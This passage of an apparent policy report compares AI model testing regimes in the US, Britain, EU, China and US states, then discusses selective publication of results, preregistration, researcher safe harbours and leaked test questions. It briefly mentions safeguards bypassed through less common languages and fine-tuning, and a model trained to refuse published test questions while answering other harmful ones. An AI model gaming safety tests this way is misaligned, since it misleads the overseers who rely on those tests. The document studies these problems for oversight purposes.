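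The Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its work on testing. A panel of 60 independent experts will help with enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For now, the EU can demand a model, unlike Britain's experienced testing institute, but has yet to show that it can test one.

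### What China tests before a service launches

In China, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They must also file their algorithms with the central CAC. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "dual filing" requirement.

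The provider has to carry out a security assessment, either itself or through a firm it hires. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, set pass rates for it:

- The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
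- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to answer.

With the smallest permitted samples, a model could still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers, responding to 15 forbidden questions and refusing 15 legitimate ones. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025, so the current figures may differ.

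The advantage of China's fixed pass rates is that a provider can't decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. Neither the EU's Code nor California's law sets any, though signatories of the Code define their own risk levels and explain in advance how they will use them. But the Chinese tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them all and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks, as long as it refused the questions on the refusal list.

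Chinese developers may also arrange tests of more dangerous abilities. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluations of GLM-4.6 had covered hacking, scheming and the model's awareness of its situation. It said testers had no limit on the number of prompts and could publish without the company's approval once the model was released. The terms as described are generous, but the description comes from Z.ai's own survey response, and few details of the tests have been published.

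The average filing time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is roughly 40 business days, twice the Code's benchmark for a test, but nobody has disclosed how officials divide that time between testing and paperwork.

### Why 868 registered services aren't 868 frontier models

The CAC regularly announces newly filed services, so China has by far the largest official count of any country:

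| End of month | Services filed nationally |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The first two figures come from Cui (2025), the third from CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) and the fourth from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last figure adds 48 filings from January and February, reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 from March and April, which Digital Policy Alert reported in May. The total has since grown. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, lists seven AI services that run on phones among July's filings.

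Apps that call an already filed model go on a separate local register, which held 530 entries by the end of April 2026. Adding the two registers gives 1,398 entries but counts some models many times.

Even the 868 services may share models, since a company can offer the same model in a chatbot and a writing assistant. Reports often don't distinguish services from models. The headline of The Express Tribune's *China says 700 generative AI models filed as tech breakthroughs accelerate* (2025) uses "models" for what the article calls "products". Officials also mix the terms. Cui quotes a CAC official who referred to more than 490 "big models", and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims over 200 "large models" for the city.

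Capability also doesn't determine who has to file in China. A developer must file a modest chatbot for the general public, but generally not a much stronger model that it uses only internally. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified only 33 models worldwide above the EU's compute threshold, while the Chinese register already had more than ten times as many entries.

The register can't establish that a particular model was tested before release, even when everyone agrees the model is at the frontier, because it lists services such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. An entry called "DeepSeek" doesn't show whether officials assessed R1, V4 or some later version. An entry earns a 1 on the openness scale used earlier, because the public can infer that an assessment took place but learns nothing about the result.

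### What California requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers that train models above its compute threshold and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

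These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but it doesn't require the developer to use any. An August 2025 version of the bill included independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's outline (2025). In the final law, the section with the same number instead requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

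A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so in the report.

This modest requirement is still very useful for measuring coverage, because models whose status was unknown can be counted as tested or not tested. If GPT-6 Sol is above the threshold, OpenAI must by law publish some account of outside testers' involvement. That account may be vague. A statement such as "Several outside organisations supported our assessment" would leave out who they were, which version they had and what they did.

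The law's definition of deployment suits this kind of counting. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the third party has it mainly for evaluation. A developer therefore has a duty to publish when it gives a few customers a preview, but not when it gives METR a checkpoint to evaluate.

California's law lets developers include the required information in a system card, so the first reports have probably already appeared in that form, most likely as the cards Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. The law doesn't require a public list of covered models, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company has failed to publish a required report.

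California requires developers to publish disclosures that similar EU duties send to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This gives the public a firmer right to a summary in California and officials a firmer right to the details in the EU. Californian developers can redact trade secrets and security information, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

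SB 53 also covers models used only inside the company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined data on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to cover tests.

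### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline will speed up reports of failures, but these reports usually concern problems that testing missed or did not cover.

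Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

An audit of a developer differs from a test of a model, because an auditor might confirm that the company followed its own testing rules without sending the model any prompts. The timing also differs. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between September and November 2026, and a yearly audit could easily have come after all three. An audit would still be valuable if it caught a company skipping tests it had promised to do, which outsiders can rarely detect from a system card.

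### The regimes side by side

The EU and state columns in the table mostly describe developers' legal duties, while the British column describes what the institute has done. "Unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from public sources.

| | US federal | Britain | EU | China | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models caught | Models above a secret hacking threshold; the institute also tests others | Models the institute selects and can obtain | Models with systemic risk; no public list known | Public services that could shape opinion | In California, models above a compute threshold |
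| Compulsion | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law, with a voluntary Code as one way to comply | Law | Law |
| Tester | Government agencies | Government institute | Developer, plus outsiders under the Code unless an exception applies | Provider or a firm it hires; officials' own testing unknown | Developer; outsiders optional in California; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Risks | Hacking, with biology and chemistry at the institute | Hacking, biology, safeguards and others | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Mostly harmful or forbidden content | Catastrophic risks in California |
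| Access and time | Up to 30 days before trusted partners; depth of access unknown | Agreed case by case; often days | "Adequate" access; 20 business days as an example | Access unknown; filing averages two months in Beijing | California sets no minimum |
| What officials see | Their own results | Their own results | Model Report, normally by release day | The provider's filing; further details unknown | Public reports, plus confidential summaries on internal use in California |
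| What the public sees | No report on an American model since 2024 | Some results, often pooled or after release | A summary, where necessary | Names of filed services | In California, a summary of assessments, results and outsiders' involvement |

Compulsory and voluntary regimes differ in who tests models and what developers must disclose, as well as in strictness. British government experts have tested models that developers were not legally required to hand over. California doesn't require officials to test models, but large developers there must disclose information about their risk assessments. The EU's system could become the most thorough of the five if the AI Office checks developers' reports and runs its own tests. Public evidence so far shows only that the Office has sent questions and is reviewing the answers.

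Any ranking of the regimes would mostly reflect how much weight the rater gave to compulsion, thoroughness and openness. Suppose each is scored out of 10. A voluntary regime with deep tests and decent public reports gets 0, 9 and 6, and a compulsory regime with shallow tests and a bare public register gets 10, 2 and 3. Both total 15. Counting compulsion double puts the compulsory regime ahead by 25 to 15, while counting thoroughness double instead puts the voluntary one ahead by 24 to 17.

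Each unknown cell would also have to enter the score as a range, like undisclosed testing in a count of models. With this many unknowns, the ranges for different regimes would probably overlap.

Ranking the regimes would also treat them as alternatives, when several can apply to the same model. An American developer might let the US government test a model's hacking abilities, hire an outside biology specialist to satisfy the EU's Code, and disclose the specialist's involvement in a report that California requires. California's rule would then reveal testing done for the EU's Code, but scoring each regime separately would not show this.

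## What is lost and gained when results are kept from the public or from researchers?

Every regime compared so far keeps some test results from the public, sometimes for a good reason, such as when a result would reveal an unfixed flaw. But if the people who decide what to publish also want the model to look good, the published results can mislead readers even when each one is accurate.

### How accurate reports can give a false picture

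Suppose five of 20 pre-release tests find a serious problem, and developers publish all 15 clean results but only one of the five bad ones. Readers see one problem in 16 results, a rate of about 6%, when the true rate is 25%. Checking the 16 reports more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference, because nothing in them is wrong.

The distortion depends on how much more often developers publish clean results than bad ones:

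published rate = (p × b) ÷ (p × b + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the true problem rate, b is the share of bad results that developers publish, and c is the share of clean ones. In the example, p is 0.25, b is 0.2 and c is 1. If b and c are equal, the published rate matches the true rate, however small b and c are. If developers published two of the five bad results and six of the 15 clean ones, readers would have less information because 12 results would stay secret, but they would still see the true rate of 25%.

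*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting as a failure of disclosure, for example when a team runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. Nobody knows how common this is in pre-deployment evaluation, since the evidence would be in the unpublished results.

The best-documented AI case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, and luck typically moved a score by 10 points, the highest score would still have been about 20 points above the average.

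Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this interest and checked the effect by submitting their own private model versions. The case is good evidence that letting companies pick which scores to publish will inflate those scores. It is only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous abilities, because Arena scores measure what users like.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once. Few other benchmarks get this much outside scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all benchmark results come from a single party. Readers therefore seldom have a second result to check against the first.

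### Announcing every test at the start

Suppose a public register had listed each of the 20 tests before it began, with the tester, the risk and a codename for the model. If developers then published the same 16 results, readers could see that four were missing. The true problem rate would have to be between 1 in 20 (5%), if all four missing tests were clean, and 5 in 20 (25%), if all four found problems. The register would reveal no results, but it would give readers a reason to ask about the missing four before accepting the published figure of 6%.

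Such a register would also show how many tested models official totals leave out. It could keep the codenames until launch, so competitors would learn little about developers' plans.

Preregistration goes further by having testers write down in advance how they will run and score a test, and what result would change their conclusion. This prevents selection within a single test, where someone tries several ways of analysing the data and reports the most convenient. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, reports that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. An exploratory part of the study compared 384 combinations of analytic choices, and a developer who could pick from that many after seeing the results could probably find a flattering one.

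The same study calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It borrows other protections from clinical trials, including blinding, which keeps people from seeing information that could bias their judgement.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's chemical or biological dangers. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party lets a developer keep a sensitive threshold secret and still prove later that it didn't change.

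*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that researchers can game registration by exploring the data first and then registering only the studies they expect to go well. A developer could similarly run a quick hacking test in private and register the official one only if the model looked safe. Requiring tests to be registered on the day an outside tester receives a checkpoint would make this harder, though it wouldn't cover tests by the developer's own staff. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* adds that a register would miss private work and might draw attention to hazardous research.

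These points are all arguments, because so few AI safety tests have been registered that there is hardly any direct evidence on whether registration would lead testers to publish more bad results. The calculation of the missing four doesn't depend on whether it would, only on the list of tests being complete.

### Published results, confidential results and the model itself

Keeping results from the public needn't mean keeping them from every researcher. Outsiders can have three kinds of access, and each lets them check different things:

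| Access | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the conclusions follow from the results, and how models compare | Whether anyone left out a bad result |
| Confidential results, for vetted researchers | Whether the public summary is fair to the full results and transcripts | Anything the developer didn't hand over |
| The released model | Whether a result holds up, and risks that nobody tested for | How an earlier checkpoint behaved, or what the developer knew before release |

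In the example of 20 tests, a vetted researcher who saw all the results could announce that five had found serious problems, without naming a model or describing a flaw. This would tell the public the true rate while giving attackers almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories already handle companies' secrets this way. They also argue that publication alone can't replace such reviews, because many of the details need expert interpretation and some should stay confidential. But the public would have to trust the researcher, who may depend on the developer for future access.

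Researchers rely least on a developer's honesty when they can test the released model themselves. After earlier models came out, independent researchers found that people could get past safeguards by writing in less common languages, and could remove them by fine-tuning models through the developers' own services. Developers might have found these weaknesses themselves, but the researchers didn't have to wait for them to do so.

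Even this access can be incomplete. Researchers often test models through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts directly. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, warns that an API test may miss the effects of a chatbot's memory of the user or of filters that exist only in the app. Testing the app itself on a large scale is difficult because companies limit the rate of requests and block automated visitors.

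### What discourages independent testing after release

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without explanation.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem and repeatedly lost access to it, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. They acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

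Fear of losing an account may matter more than the number of suspensions, because researchers need the same account for their other work. According to the same paper, some researchers wait for somebody else to go first, choose milder attacks than they would like, or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence, which comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, shows that the problem exists but not how much research it prevents. It also leaves out anyone too worried to begin.

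Studies of social media companies describe a similar pattern. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that researchers who rely on a company for data may be less willing to publish work based on data they collected without its help. Selective publication can therefore affect independent research too, even if no company asks anyone to suppress a result.

The terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI were still restrictive in November 2025, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues collected them for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). OpenAI required users to get its approval for any national security use, but the researchers found no direct link for applying. They conclude that the terms would prohibit research on breaching a model's safeguards, however useful it was. They studied the wording of the terms, not their enforcement, and didn't interview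 affected researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* raises the same problem for researchers who jailbreak models to assess threats to US national security. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking companies to protect this kind of work.

Company figures on bans don't show how often researchers are banned. Anthropic's *System Trust Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. Nearly all of the banned users may have had nothing to do with research, but if one banned account in 100,000 belonged to a safety researcher, that would be 114 researchers in six months. A separate count of bans that researchers appealed would be easy to publish and much more informative.

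Researchers' legal risk in the United States comes mainly from contracts and two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In October 2024, the government refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from section 1201. Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the government attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

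The refusal was partly good news for researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, officials said that three common methods don't by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around request limits. Researchers who use them could still face a claim under the other law or for breach of contract.

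The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal one, under which the company won't sue, and a technical one, under which it will either leave researchers' accounts open or give them a transparent appeal. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies. That would improve on the policies Meta and Anthropic had in 2024, under which the company alone judged whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

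Protections for researchers have improved somewhat since then. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can use. The EU Code's promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers technical measures as well as legal ones. But developers set the criteria for choosing those evaluators, so a researcher whom no developer has chosen may not be protected.

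### Could published results help attackers?

A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to design a pathogen would also serve as instructions. A criminal could use even a bare score to choose a model. The people harmed would have had no say in the decision to publish, and nobody could take the report back. When the possible harm is this large, a small chance that an attacker reads the report can outweigh the benefit to thousands of honest readers.

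The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes disclosure as a complex trade-off. It acknowledges that publishing more increases trust in a result and helps other researchers repeat it. The claim that publishing could endanger the public by helping attackers rests mostly on argument so far. The lack of well-documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas.

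Delaying publication helps when the developer can fix the flaw. If a fix takes ten days, publishing immediately gives attackers ten days to use the flaw. They get none if publication waits 30 business days, the EU Code's normal limit for tests done after release. Security researchers usually allow 90 days. Delays don't help with open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using the unfixed version. For those models, publishing the conclusion without the prompts is safer.

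Pooling results across models hides which ones are dangerous and which are safe. Suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests to each of ten models and report that the models answered 10% of the requests overall. Each model may have answered ten, or one may have answered all 100 while the other nine refused everything.

Secrecy can help attackers too, if it stops other developers from learning about a flaw that their own models share. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight coordinate with other organisations. Without such coordination, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which could deter someone who broke a company's terms to find the flaw. The paper proposes a single form that can send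 the same report to several developers at once, with no need to make it public.

### Hiding the questions and publishing the scores

Once test questions are public, they can end up in the data used to train the next model, which may then score well by remembering the answers. Suppose a model can answer half of a test's questions without having seen them, but it saw 40% of the questions during training and gets all of those right. It will score 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%.

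Singh and colleagues found experimental evidence of a closely related problem when they trained versions of a model on increasing shares of data from Chatbot Arena and ran them on a test with similar questions. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training data only resembled the test, so a model that had seen the actual questions might gain even more.

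If the questions in a safeguard test leaked, a dangerous model could look safe. A developer could train a model to refuse the 600 published questions, and it might still answer other harmful ones.

Testers can avoid this by keeping the questions secret and publishing the results. Scale AI did so with DualChem, its set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop reports that models generally got about half of the questions right and the best got about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially harmful. Readers can learn this worrying and useful finding without seeing the questions.

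NIST started a broader programme in July 2026. Its testbed runs models on hidden data, and NIST promises to publish each eligible model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). That would make the testbed more open about individual models than NIST's own AI institute has been since July. But the testbed began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video, and taking part is voluntary. The programme is evidence that a government agency is willing to combine secret questions with named results when the subject is harmless. It hasn't yet required the harder decision of whether to name a model that is good at making weapons.

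Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a perfect model will score 90%, and readers will blame the model. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing a few sample questions, letting vetted researchers inspect the rest, and releasing old questions when they replace them.

A test can also leak while it is running, because a developer that hosts its own model can usually see the prompts. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to train on independent evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. Outsiders can't easily verify that promise, so testers with very sensitive questions would be wise to run the model on their own computers if the developer agrees.

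### Would developers submit fewer models?

Publishing results could make testing worse where developers are free to refuse it. Suppose ten models are due for release and three have serious problems. If results stay confidential, the developers submit all ten, the testers find the problems and the developers fix them. If the testers publish everything, the developers of those three models suspect trouble and refuse testing. The testers examine the other seven, find nothing and report a problem rate of 0%, although the true rate across all ten is 30%. The three dangerous models are then released without being fixed.

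METR and Redwood Research acknowledged after the Hugging Face incident that testers take this possibility seriously. But there is little evidence of how developers respond to bad publicity, and one recent case suggests they may tolerate it. OpenAI approved METR's unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and in November it agreed to let METR examine one of its training runs. METR is well known, however, and shutting it out would have made news. The company might stop working with a small university group that had an equally damaging result.

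Showing developers the results early and giving them time to respond is a partial remedy, because the published report can then describe both the problem and the fix, which is much less embarrassing than the problem alone. Testers can also promise to publish only pooled results for the first year and name the models later, when most customers will have moved on to newer ones.

Publishing refusals would help even more. In the example, readers of a list showing seven clean tests and three refusals would know that the problem rate was between 0% and 30%. Refusing would then be harder, because customers could ask the three developers why they had refused. The British institute's director did something like this by telling Parliament that the institute hadn't received Mythos 5.1. A refusal can have an innocent explanation, such as a government's request to wait, so a fair list would give each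 developer's reason next to its name.
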